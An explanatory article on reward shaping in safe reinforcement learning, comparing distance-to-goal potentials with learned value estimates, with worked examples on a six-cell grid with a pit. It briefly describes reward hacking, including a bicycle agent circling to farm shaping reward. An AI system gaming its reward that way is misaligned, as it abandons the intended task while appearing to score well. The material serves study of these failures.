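# Distance-to-goal rewards and learned reward estimates in safe reinforcement learning

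## Two ways to give a state its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The task reward defines the agent's goal, and people use it to judge the result.

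In many tasks this reward comes rarely. For example, a robot is rewarded only when the part is in its slot, and a game-playing program only when it wins. Designers therefore often guide the agent with a score for how promising each state is. They can calculate the score by a fixed rule, typically from the distance left to the goal, or train a second model to estimate it from experience or human judgement. The choice affects how fast the agent learns, what it ends up doing and how much damage it does along the way. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to limit that damage.

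### Returns, values and the Q-learning update

An episode is one run of a task, from a start state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives an example with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters.

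The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and the entries usually start at zero. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s', it changes one entry:

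Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s', and it counts as zero if the episode has ended. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference the update adds to the old estimate.

Murphy works through a corridor of three cells, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The exit beyond s₃ pays 1 and the exit at the other end pays nothing. In the first episode the agent wanders back and forth, eventually leaves by the paying exit, and changes a single entry, the one for that last step, from 0 to 1. In the second episode it steps from s₂ to s₃. The step pays nothing, but the best entry for s₃ is now 1, so the entry for the step becomes

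0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9.

At that step, a learning rate of 0.5 would have moved the entry halfway, to 0.45. In the third episode, the entry for the step from s₁ to s₂ rises to 0.81, as the reward's effect reaches one cell further back each episode.

Q-learning with a table provably converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee doesn't cover how long convergence takes, and it no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, as it must in large problems.

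### Why sparse reward is slow

Reward is dense when the agent receives some after almost every action, and sparse when it comes only after a long and specific sequence of actions. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), which gives these definitions, describes sparse tasks as almost impossible to solve with undirected exploration.

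Until the first success, every entry in the table is zero, so all actions tie and the agent moves at random. The standard exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the highest-rated action most of the time and a random one with small probability ε, which doesn't help when all the ratings are equal. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and any mistake ends the episode, random play succeeds about once in a trillion episodes. After the first success, the agent still has to propagate the reward back to earlier states along the route.

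Sparse reward can also be made workable without guiding the agent towards the goal. Earlier analyses had found that an uninformed learner needs at least exponential time on goal-reaching tasks, even when every action has a predictable effect. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a small penalty for every action, or a change in the table's starting values, makes the problem tractable. With a penalty, the value of an action that the agent has tried without success drops below the values of untried actions, so the agent keeps trying new ones. Neither change contains information about where the goal lies, so a fair test of a distance rule or a learned estimate should compare it with these simple fixes as well as with sparse reward alone.

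"Sparse" also covers two different difficulties. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, pull them apart in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The agent chooses a series of velocities and receives most of its reward according to where it lands relative to a target. The reward follows a bell curve around the target, so a narrow curve means that few landing points pay (spatial sparsity). The payment comes only at the end (temporal sparsity). Let d be the distance between the agent's initial landing point and the target, in units of the target's effective width, which includes the spread from the agent's own exploration. For large d the learning time grows roughly as

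exp(d²/2) / d².

By this formula, moving the start from three widths away to four multiplies the learning time by about 19, and moving it from four to five multiplies it by a further 58. The formula does not include the number of time steps. Delaying the reward adds only a second, fairly short phase in which the agent already hits the target and straightens its path.

The same model offers a reason to use distance rewards. If the bell curve is wide enough, the reward is effectively a quadratic function of distance to the target, so it slopes towards the goal from everywhere and learning is fast. But adjusting the amount of exploration as learning proceeds also prevents learning time from growing exponentially with distance. It grows with the cube of the distance instead.

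It is less clear how far this finding generalizes. In the model, the agent chooses all its moves at the start, each time step has its own parameters, and the policy is linear. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that the model explains every environment. It also adjusts the policy directly and keeps no table of values, so nothing in it corresponds to the way reward spreads from cell to cell in the corridor. The finding that delaying reward does little to hinder learning may well not hold for Q-learning.

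The share of transitions that give a reward is a poor guide to how hard a task is. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a map with 101 transitions, of which only the three that lead to the goal give a reward. Deleting some of the unrewarded transitions raises the share, but the agent then reached the goal less often over 200,000 steps of random exploration, because the deleted transitions had been useful routes through the map.

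Density alone does not make a reward effective. In an experiment in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), a computer-optimised reward for every state outperformed sparse rewards under Q-learning. A second, equally dense reward did much worse because it had a tiny action gap, meaning that the best action in a state was worth hardly more than the next best. The optimised reward's intermediate rewards were also all negative, so collecting them could never look better than reaching the goal.

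### Two sources and three uses

A distance-to-goal heuristic is a fixed rule that scores a state by its distance from the goal under a chosen measure. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses two typical heuristics. On a grid of eight cells by six, it takes the Manhattan distance, which is the number of horizontal plus vertical cells to the goal, and divides it by the maximum of 12 to get a score between 0 and 1. For Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes, it uses the length of the shortest path found by a search algorithm. The two measures can differ widely, since a cell just across a wall from the goal may be close by Manhattan distance but many steps away by the shortest path.

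A secondary learner is a model trained alongside or before the agent. It can estimate immediate reward, as a reward model does when it predicts human ratings, or future return, as the agent's own Q-values do. It can also estimate danger, as a safety critic does when it predicts the chance or cost of future failure from a state and action. These quantities can differ in the same state, so a learner that estimates one well may be useless for another. For example, a robot at the top of a staircase with its goal on the floor below has zero immediate reward, high expected return, and high danger.

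The two sources can overlap. Murphy describes a dense reward that measures the similarity between a camera image and a goal in words. The formula is fixed, but its inputs come from a trained vision-language model. A useful test, from Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is whether the scoring rule changes after the agent's training begins. A distance rule gives different numbers in different states, but the rule itself does not change. Neither does a reward model that its designers train in advance and then freeze. An estimate that improves while the agent learns does change, so theorems about fixed scoring rules do not automatically cover it.

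A score's effect also depends on how it is used in training. It can be added to the task reward as a shaping term, in which case people still judge the agent by the task reward alone. One form of shaping term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance. The score can also replace the task reward throughout training. Bahrpeyma points out that policy invariance then has no meaning unless an explicit construction ties the replacement to the original task. Finally, the score can serve as a measure of danger, kept separate from the reward and used to limit, veto or inform the agent's actions.

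| Use | Fixed heuristic | Secondary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping term | Bonus for moving closer to the goal | Bonus from an estimate of future return |
| Replacement reward | Negative distance to the goal as the only reward | Reward model of human preferences |
| Measure of danger | Distance to the nearest hazard | Safety critic |

The fixed rule in the bottom row measures distance to a hazard. Distance to the goal is a poor measure of danger unless the layout happens to make the two correspond. They do correspond in island navigation, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* notes that moving away from the goal there coincides with moving towards the water. Leike and colleagues (2017) built that environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* and gave the agent its Manhattan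 distance to the nearest water cell as side information. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) added this distance to the state the agent observes and left the reward unchanged. The agent learned low Q-values for cells beside the water and high ones for cells three steps away.

Even a correct distance to the hazard describes only the present. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy every constraint now from those where a given policy will keep satisfying them. A car twenty metres from a wall belongs to the first set at any speed, but belongs to the second only if its driver can and will brake in time. A learned estimate is meant to identify the second set. It usually has the same form as a Q-value, with costs in place of rewards, and *SGPC* (2026), a safe-learning method, defines the two side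 by side. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the policy and has to be learned from data, which may have to include some failures.

### What counts as safe

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning to maximise expected return while ensuring reasonable performance or respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during training is a separate achievement from safety afterwards, and a system can commit few violations in deployment after committing many in training. For example, an agent that crashes ten thousand times in a simulator may drive well on the road.

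Which of them matters depends on where training takes place. *SB-TRPO* (2025) considers only the finished policy, assuming that training happens in simulation or another setting that contains the damage. Leike and colleagues require the agent in island navigation to stay out of the water "even during learning". That is hard for standard methods, since most exploration rules are, as García and Fernández put it, blind to the risk of actions. Such rules are as likely to make a random move beside a cliff as in an open field.

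In a third sense, the final policy is safe if it does what its designers intended. Counting violations cannot establish this, because the count covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. An agent may score highly on its training reward but fail the intended task, which is called reward hacking, and still commit no listed violation. An agent that stands still may also avoid every listed violation without doing the task.

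For the harms that designers can list, the usual formal treatment is the constrained problem. Besides the reward, the environment returns a constraint cost, for instance 1 for every collision. The agent must

maximise the expected discounted reward, subject to expected discounted cost ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, object that this leaves the designer to find the penalty that balances performance against safety. With an explicit limit, the learning algorithm looks for the balance itself.

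The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it despite rare, severe failures. Tomilin and colleagues call a final policy safe if its mean cost per episode, over 128 test episodes, stays below 25; they report violations during training separately. A policy that incurred a cost of 2,000 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest would average 20 in the long run and satisfy the limit. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit at zero for this kind of setting, on the ground that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Expected reward has the same weakness. In an example that García and Fernández reproduce, maximising expected return selects a policy with an expected return of 311 + 2γ that can fall to 44 + 2γ, over one that never falls below its expected 310 + 2γ.

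### A six-cell example

A grid with three columns and two rows is small enough that we can work out by hand how these choices interact. Coordinates give the column first, then the row.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0,1) free | (1,1) free | (2,1) free |
| Row 0 | (0,0) start | (1,0) pit | (2,0) goal |

The agent moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically. Entering the pit gives a reward of −c, where c > 0, and the episode continues. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9. The direct route runs through the pit and takes two moves. The safe route goes up to row 1, across two columns and back down, which takes four moves.

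## Proofs about fixed distance rewards

The simplest distance reward is positive when the agent gets closer to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this reward with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Progress towards the goal earned a reward, while riding away from it cost nothing. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

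Circling earned reward because the reward function rewarded moving towards the goal but did not penalise moving away. If the goal lies outside a circle of radius r, the circle's farthest point is 2r further from the goal than its nearest point, so each lap earns the reward for 2r of approach. A straight ride earns the reward for its distance only once, but laps can be repeated. At a radius of 20 metres, a hundred laps earn as much as four kilometres of real progress.

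Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a few states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, there is no discounting, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each forward-and-back pair gains 1, and the agent can repeat it without limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the pair totals −2, the same as two steps without the designer's changes.

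Discounting does not remove the problem. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recreated the bicycle case on a 20 by 20 grid with γ = 0.99. The goal was in the bottom right corner, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. Alternating right and left forever earns 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, in discounted bonuses. The direct route takes about 40 moves and earns a little over 30, plus the reward for reaching the goal. Over 100 episodes the agent's performance got worse as it learned the loop and stopped pursuing the goal. A similar bonus did less harm when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, where the aim is to keep going for as long as possible.

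### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s' the shaping term

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

They proved that this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential, even one that is a poor guide to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong.

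The proof comes from adding up the shaping terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After N steps the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions have no influence on its starting state. So every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, and the Q-values with shaping are

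Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal.

The result also holds for the constrained problem. The designer shapes only the reward, so the same policies satisfy the cost limit as before. Their returns from a given start state also keep the same order, so the best policy among them does not change.

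### Distance on the six-cell grid

The six-cell grid shows the difference between rewarding a state's score and rewarding the change in that score. Under the task reward, the direct route through the pit returns −c + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 − c, and the safe route returns 0.9³ = 0.729, so the safe route is better when c exceeds 0.171.

The Manhattan distance to the goal is 2 at the start, 1 at the pit, and 3, 2 and 1 along the upper row. A designer might add −distance to the reward on each arrival, or use −distance as the potential. With γ = 0.9, the moves then give the following rewards.

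| Move | Task reward | Added −distance | Added shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to pit | −c | −1 | 1.1 |
| Pit to goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start to (0,1) | 0 | −3 | −0.7 |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | 0 | −2 | 1.2 |
| (1,1) to (2,1) | 0 | −1 | 1.1 |
| (2,1) to goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With −distance as plain reward, the direct route returns −1 − c + 0.9 = −0.1 − c. The safe route returns −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 + 0.729 = −4.881. The safe route is now better only if c exceeds 4.781, about 28 times the original threshold. At c = 1, an optimal agent walks through the pit, although under the task reward that route returns −0.1 and the safe route returns 0.729. The plain reward penalizes the agent for every cell it visits on the way, so a detour adds penalties even when it is the right choice.

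With the potential, the shaping terms add up to 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 on the direct route and −0.7 + 1.08 + 0.891 + 0.729 = 2 on the safe route. Both sums equal −Φ(s₀), as expected from the proof, so the threshold stays at 0.171.

If the designer drops the factor γ from the shaping term and rewards the plain reduction in distance, Φ(s') − Φ(s), the direct route receives 1.9 and the safe route only 1.439. This moves the threshold to 0.632. It also gives a small loop a positive reward, since a step forward and a step back yield 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

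The correct shaping term is odd too, because it rewards the agent for standing still, for instance by pushing against the outer wall. The agent's potential does not change, but the shaping term is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which for Φ = −distance equals (1 − γ) times the distance. The agent therefore receives 0.2 per step for standing at the start and 0.3 at (0,1), which is further from the goal.

This reward for waiting does not increase the total from shaping. An agent that waits at the start for k steps collects 2(1 − 0.9ᵏ) in shaping. Any route it then takes to the goal adds 2 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 2 discounted by the k-step delay. The total is 2 for any k, and also 2 if the agent waits forever. Policies therefore differ only in their task return, which waiting lowers by delaying the task reward.

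Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from shaping. With discounting and a negative potential, this isn't literally true of the cycle taken alone, as in the example of the agent at the wall. Bahrpeyma writes more carefully that steps in a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total shaped return by looping.

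### What the necessity clause covers

The theorem also has a converse, whose wording *Robusta* (2021) reproduces. If an extra reward cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then for some transition function and task reward, no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. The converse guarantees only that at least one such case exists, so the extra reward may be harmless in many other tasks.

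Adding −distance on arrival is an extra reward of this unsafe kind. On the grid, it changes which route is best when c is between 0.171 and 4.781. It makes no difference at c = 0.1, where the best route runs through the pit with or without it, or at c = 5, where the safe route is best either way. A designer who knows the layout and the costs can check whether the added reward changes the best route. Without that knowledge, only the potential form is guaranteed to leave the best route unchanged.

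*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible, such as those through walls, but nothing else about how the environment behaves. For this designer, potential-based bonuses are still the only additive ones that are always safe, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, separate actions could lead to them.

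A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can add a bonus that isn't a difference of potentials and still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a task that never ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of a bonus whose expected value is the same for every action in every state. The designer would have to fit such a bonus to the probabilities of the particular environment.

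### Where an episode ends

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) dropped out of the proof above because N went to infinity. In an episode that ends, this term remains, and it depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first adds γ × 1,000, and entering the second adds 100 + γ × 10. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first ending, even though it has no task reward.

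His remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state that ends the episode, which makes the sum −Φ(s₀) again. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode, so the same cell may need a potential of zero in one episode and its usual potential in another. Grześ had earlier suggested making the final shaping term zero, but that fails because the agent can keep the differences in potential it has accumulated up to one step before the end.

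On the six-cell grid, −distance is zero at the goal. Many designers prefer positive scores and might use 10 − distance, which gives the goal a potential of 10. If they don't reset that potential to zero, the leftover term adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the direct route and 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561 to the safe route. The difference of 1.539 raises the threshold for c from 0.171 to 1.71.

Setting terminal potentials to zero can give an agent a large immediate reward for an unsafe move. Suppose a fall into the pit ended the episode. The pit's potential would then have to be zero, and the step into it would earn a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = 2, more than any other move on the grid. The theorem still holds, since every complete path earns a total of 2 in shaping, and falling still incurs the penalty c and forfeits the goal reward. But the agent that falls gets the whole 2 at once. With a negative potential,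 any move that ends the episode early earns an immediate shaping reward like this, and a crash is often the quickest way to end an episode.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

Invariance concerns the policies that are optimal at the end. For Q-learning with a table, Wiewiora worked out what shaping does before that. He compared a learner that receives the shaping term with one that does not, but whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The second learner's update uses the bracket

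r + γ max [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

Taking the potentials out of the square brackets gives r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a), which is the first learner's bracket. Given the same experience, both learners change their entries by the same amount at every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If they choose actions by the differences between entries, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do, they also behave identically.

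A fixed potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, which the learner gradually replaces as it gains experience. Wiewiora concludes that if the values are stored in a table, one might as well enter the guess there directly. He also warns that if a potential sets the starting values too low, the search for the goal can become exponentially long, a problem that Koenig and Simmons solved with better starting values.

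The equivalence does not cover agents that choose actions by the absolute size of their Q-values, and Wiewiora left continuous states for later work. A designer cannot simply set the starting value of each state in a neural network, so adding a shaping term may still be the practical way to supply the guess. Potentials that change during training also break the equivalence, although a form of invariance still holds.

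A wrong first guess can cause many violations before the agent corrects it. With c = 0.5 on the original grid, where a fall does not end the episode, the safe route is worth 0.729 and the direct route 0.4. A Q-learner starts with a table of zeros and trains with a learning rate of 1 and the potential −distance. If it steps into the pit in its first episode and then walks on to the goal, the entry for the step into the pit becomes 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The entry for the untried move up is still 0, so the agent steps into the pit again in the next episode. The best entry at the pit is now 2, so the entry for the step into the pit rises to 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. Without shaping, the first fall would have set that entry to −0.5, and the agent would have moved up in the next episode.

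From then on, the shaped agent moves up from the start only through ε-greedy exploration. After the first such move, the entry for moving up is −0.7. If the agent follows the safe route to the goal each time, the entry rises to 0.38 on the second try, 1.27 on the third and 2.73 on the fourth, when it first exceeds 2.4. With ε = 0.1 and random moves split evenly between the two directions, one episode in twenty begins with a move up. Four such episodes therefore take 80 episodes on average, and about 76 of those 80 begin with a fall into the pit.

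In Wiewiora's terms, both moves at the start have an initial value of −2. As the agent gains experience, its estimate for the pit route rises to the true value of 0.4, while its estimate for the untried safe route stays at −2, far below the true value of 0.729. The agent eventually learns the right policy, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not limit how many times it falls into the pit before then.

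*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also notes that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount and steer exploration away from useful states. In one experiment in the safe reinforcement learning paper *RECREG* (2026), an automatically generated potential slightly destabilised learning, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy.

### Offsets and scale

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding the same number to every potential can determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time. In theory, this should make no difference, because it shifts all returns equally.

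Their argument starts from the first update of an entry. If every entry in the table begins at Q₀, the update raises the entry only when

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

A greedy agent tends to repeat actions whose value-table entries have risen and to avoid those whose entries have fallen. Müller and Kudenko therefore want the shaping reward to raise the entry for a move to higher potential, lower it for a move to lower potential, and not raise it for standing still. If the table starts at zero and there is no task reward along the way, a positive shaping reward raises an entry and a negative one lowers it. The potential −distance fails the last requirement because standing still gets a positive shaping reward.

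An offset can fix this without changing which states have higher potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the shaping term of every move between such states. Müller and Kudenko choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual task reward per step. This cancels the effect of the starting values and the step reward.

They tested this with Q-learning on a square grid, using a potential based on Manhattan distance, which was a perfect guide because the grid had no obstacles or hazards. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and averaged five runs for each setting. When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the offset matched the starting values. Even with the best possible potential, the true optimal value of each state, results still depended on the starting values. On a 25 by 25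 grid, agents using this potential converged quickly from starting values of 0 but failed to converge within 100,000 steps from 1 or −1.

When every step had a reward of −1, some runs with the matching offset converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. With γ = 0.95 and starting values of 0, this offset lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The terminal potential must be zero to preserve the optimal policy, so ending an episode anywhere adds an extra 20 to the reward. During learning, this created a false goal for some agents, which kept returning to an ordinary cell where the time limit had once cut off an episode.

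Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step. It learned faster with an offset b at or below zero than without shaping, while positive offsets ruined its performance. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. The agent solved this task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. The false-goal problem did not appear in either task. The results suggest that the sign and rough size of the offset matter for neural networks as well as for tables, though the offset can't exactly match a network's values for unvisited states because those values shift during training.

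An offset cannot correct a potential whose scale is wrong. In a task that gives a reward only at the goal, reaching the goal should look good on the first try and ending anywhere else should look bad. With a goal reward of 1 and a table initialized to zeros, this requires every non-terminal potential to lie between 0 and 1. For instance, with a potential of 4 − distance, the last step from (2,1) would give a reward of 1 − 3 = −2, penalizing the agent the first time it reached the goal.

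Dividing by 4 satisfies the bounds on the six-cell grid. With Φ = (4 − distance)/4, and zero at the goal, the reward for the first step is 0.175 − c towards the pit and −0.275 towards safety. At c = 0.5 the safe step looks better, whereas with −distance as the potential the rewards for the same steps were 0.6 and −0.7. In general, the step towards the pit looks better on a first try if c is below 1.8 with the original potential and below 0.45 with the smaller one, so a smaller cost is enough to make the safe step look better. Adding a constant to the potential would not have changed either threshold, because it affects both steps equally.

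On large maps, distance potentials can also reward steps away from the goal. With Φ = −distance and γ = 0.9, the shaping term for such a step is positive whenever the agent is more than 9 cells away. From 10 cells, for example, it is −9.9 + 10 = 0.1. With positive potentials, small steps towards the goal can instead receive a negative term. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each step forward raises the potential by a large enough proportion to outweigh the discount.

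### What invariance protects

Invariance preserves the task reward's optimal behaviour even when the designer left something out of that reward. If the designer had not penalised the pit, c would be 0, and the direct route would be optimal at 0.9 against 0.729. It would stay optimal under every potential. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for choosing medical treatments, argues that invariance is useful only if the original reward already defines ideal behaviour. In its setting, the original reward records only whether the patient dies, so the method uses potentials to build a new reward without trying to preserve the old one.

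A designer who knows about the pit can build that knowledge into the potential, but this deters falls only temporarily. Suppose the pit's potential is −4 and the others stay at −distance. Stepping in now gives a reward of −1.6 − c, which is worse than the −0.7 for going up, so a single fall is enough to turn a greedy learner away. But the agent recovers the shaping penalty when it steps from the pit to the goal, which adds 4 in shaping. After discounting, the two shaping terms sum to −1.6 + 3.6 = 2, as on every other route. This potential can reduce falls during learning, but if c is only 0.1, the optimal policy still goes through the pit. To change that, the designer has to raise c or impose a separate limit on falls.

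The potential that best guides the agent from a state is that state's true optimal value. With c = 0.5, these values are 0.729 at the start, 0.81 at (0,1) and 1 at the pit, where the value excludes the penalty for falling in. The step up then has a reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and the step into the pit has a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.729 − 0.5 = −0.329. The immediate reward now favors the step up, even though (0,1) is further from the goal than the start.

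Distance can come close to this ideal when only the length of the route matters. In one of Ng and colleagues' test grids, each step gave a reward of −1, rewards were not discounted, and moves went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues used the negative Manhattan distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. They reported that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials could substantially reduce learning time. Where hazards make some short routes bad, distance no longer approximates value, and the agent has to find the true values by solving the task or estimate them as it learns.

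## Proofs about guidance from learned values

When the potential is the optimal value V*, the shaped reward for a move is r + γV*(s') − V*(s). On average, this is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is the return the agent gives up by choosing that action. An agent with this potential could act optimally by comparing only immediate shaped rewards.

The six-cell example with c = 0.5 fits this pattern. For any c above 0.171, the shaped reward for the first step is 0.171 − c towards the pit and 0 towards safety, and every later step of the safe route also has a shaped reward of 0. At c = 0.5, an agent at (1,1) gets −0.5 for stepping down into the pit and −0.171 for turning back.

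Learned values are rarely exact, and Q-learning tends to overestimate them because its maximum favours entries with positive errors. Suppose the estimate for the pit is too high by e and the others are correct. The first reward towards the pit becomes 0.171 − c + 0.9e. With c = 0.5, this exceeds the safe step's reward of 0 when e is above 0.329/0.9, or about 0.37. But the reward for the step from the pit to the goal becomes 1 − (1 + e) = −e, which after discounting cancels the added 0.9e. The difference between the two routes' returns is therefore unchanged, and so is the optimal policy.

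The agent may still take a while to find that policy. If e = 1, the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 1, the first fall sets the entry for that step to 0.571, while the entry for the step up is 0. Every way out of the pit now has a negative reward, but the entry for an untried way out is still 0. The entry for the fall therefore stays at 0.571 until the agent has tried every way out, and a greedy agent keeps falling in until then.

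This eventual correction depends on using the estimate only as a potential. An agent that picked the move with the highest r + γV̂(s'), where V̂ is the estimate, would walk into the pit in every episode as long as the estimate stayed wrong.

### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that change as the agent learns. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping term is

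F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s).

The potential computed when the agent arrives in a state is used again when it next leaves. Arriving in s₁ therefore adds γΦ₁(s₁), and leaving it subtracts γΦ₁(s₁) after discounting. These terms cancel at every step, leaving only −Φ₀(s₀), as with a fixed potential. From any later step k, each Q-value shifts by −Φₖ(s), which is the same for every action in the state.

Under Bahrpeyma's conditions, the shaping must leave the task's own rewards and transitions unchanged, and each potential must be available when the agent acts. In a task that never ends, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. In a task with episodes, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions, and designers normally set it to zero.

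The potential does not have to settle on fixed values. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One version gave each cell a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. Another chose a random potential between 0 and the cell's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the shortest route with either potential, though more slowly than without shaping.

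Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values, because initial values can't include later revisions to the potential. When the agent enters a state whose potential has changed, the update adjusts only the Q-value of the action it just took. This can temporarily change which action has the highest Q-value, but a Q-learner that meets the usual conditions still converges to the optimal policy.

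If the potential subtracted on departure differs from the one added on arrival, shaping can change which route has the higher return. Suppose the pit's potential is 2 when the agent falls in, and the secondary learner corrects it to 1 before the agent leaves. The departure then subtracts 1 instead of 2, so the agent keeps 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9 in shaping from the pit. At c = 0.5, this raises the pit route's return from 0.4 to 1.3, ignoring the constant that both routes share, which is more than the safe route's 0.729.

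### Stored experience and self-generated potentials

Many modern agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past moves and their rewards, and train on random samples from it. The buffer holds moves from many versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three ways of handling the shaping terms for these moves.

The first is to recompute only the arrival term. A stored step into the pit then uses the pit's latest potential, while the stored step out still subtracts an old one. This recreates the mismatch above, and neither the fixed-potential nor the changing-potential version of the theorem applies.

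Another option is to recompute both terms with the current potential, Φₘ, which gives γΦₘ(s') − Φₘ(s). This is the ordinary fixed form, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged while Φₘ is in use. But each revision of the potential creates a new learning problem with different Q-values, and the theorem for changing potentials does not cover these problems.

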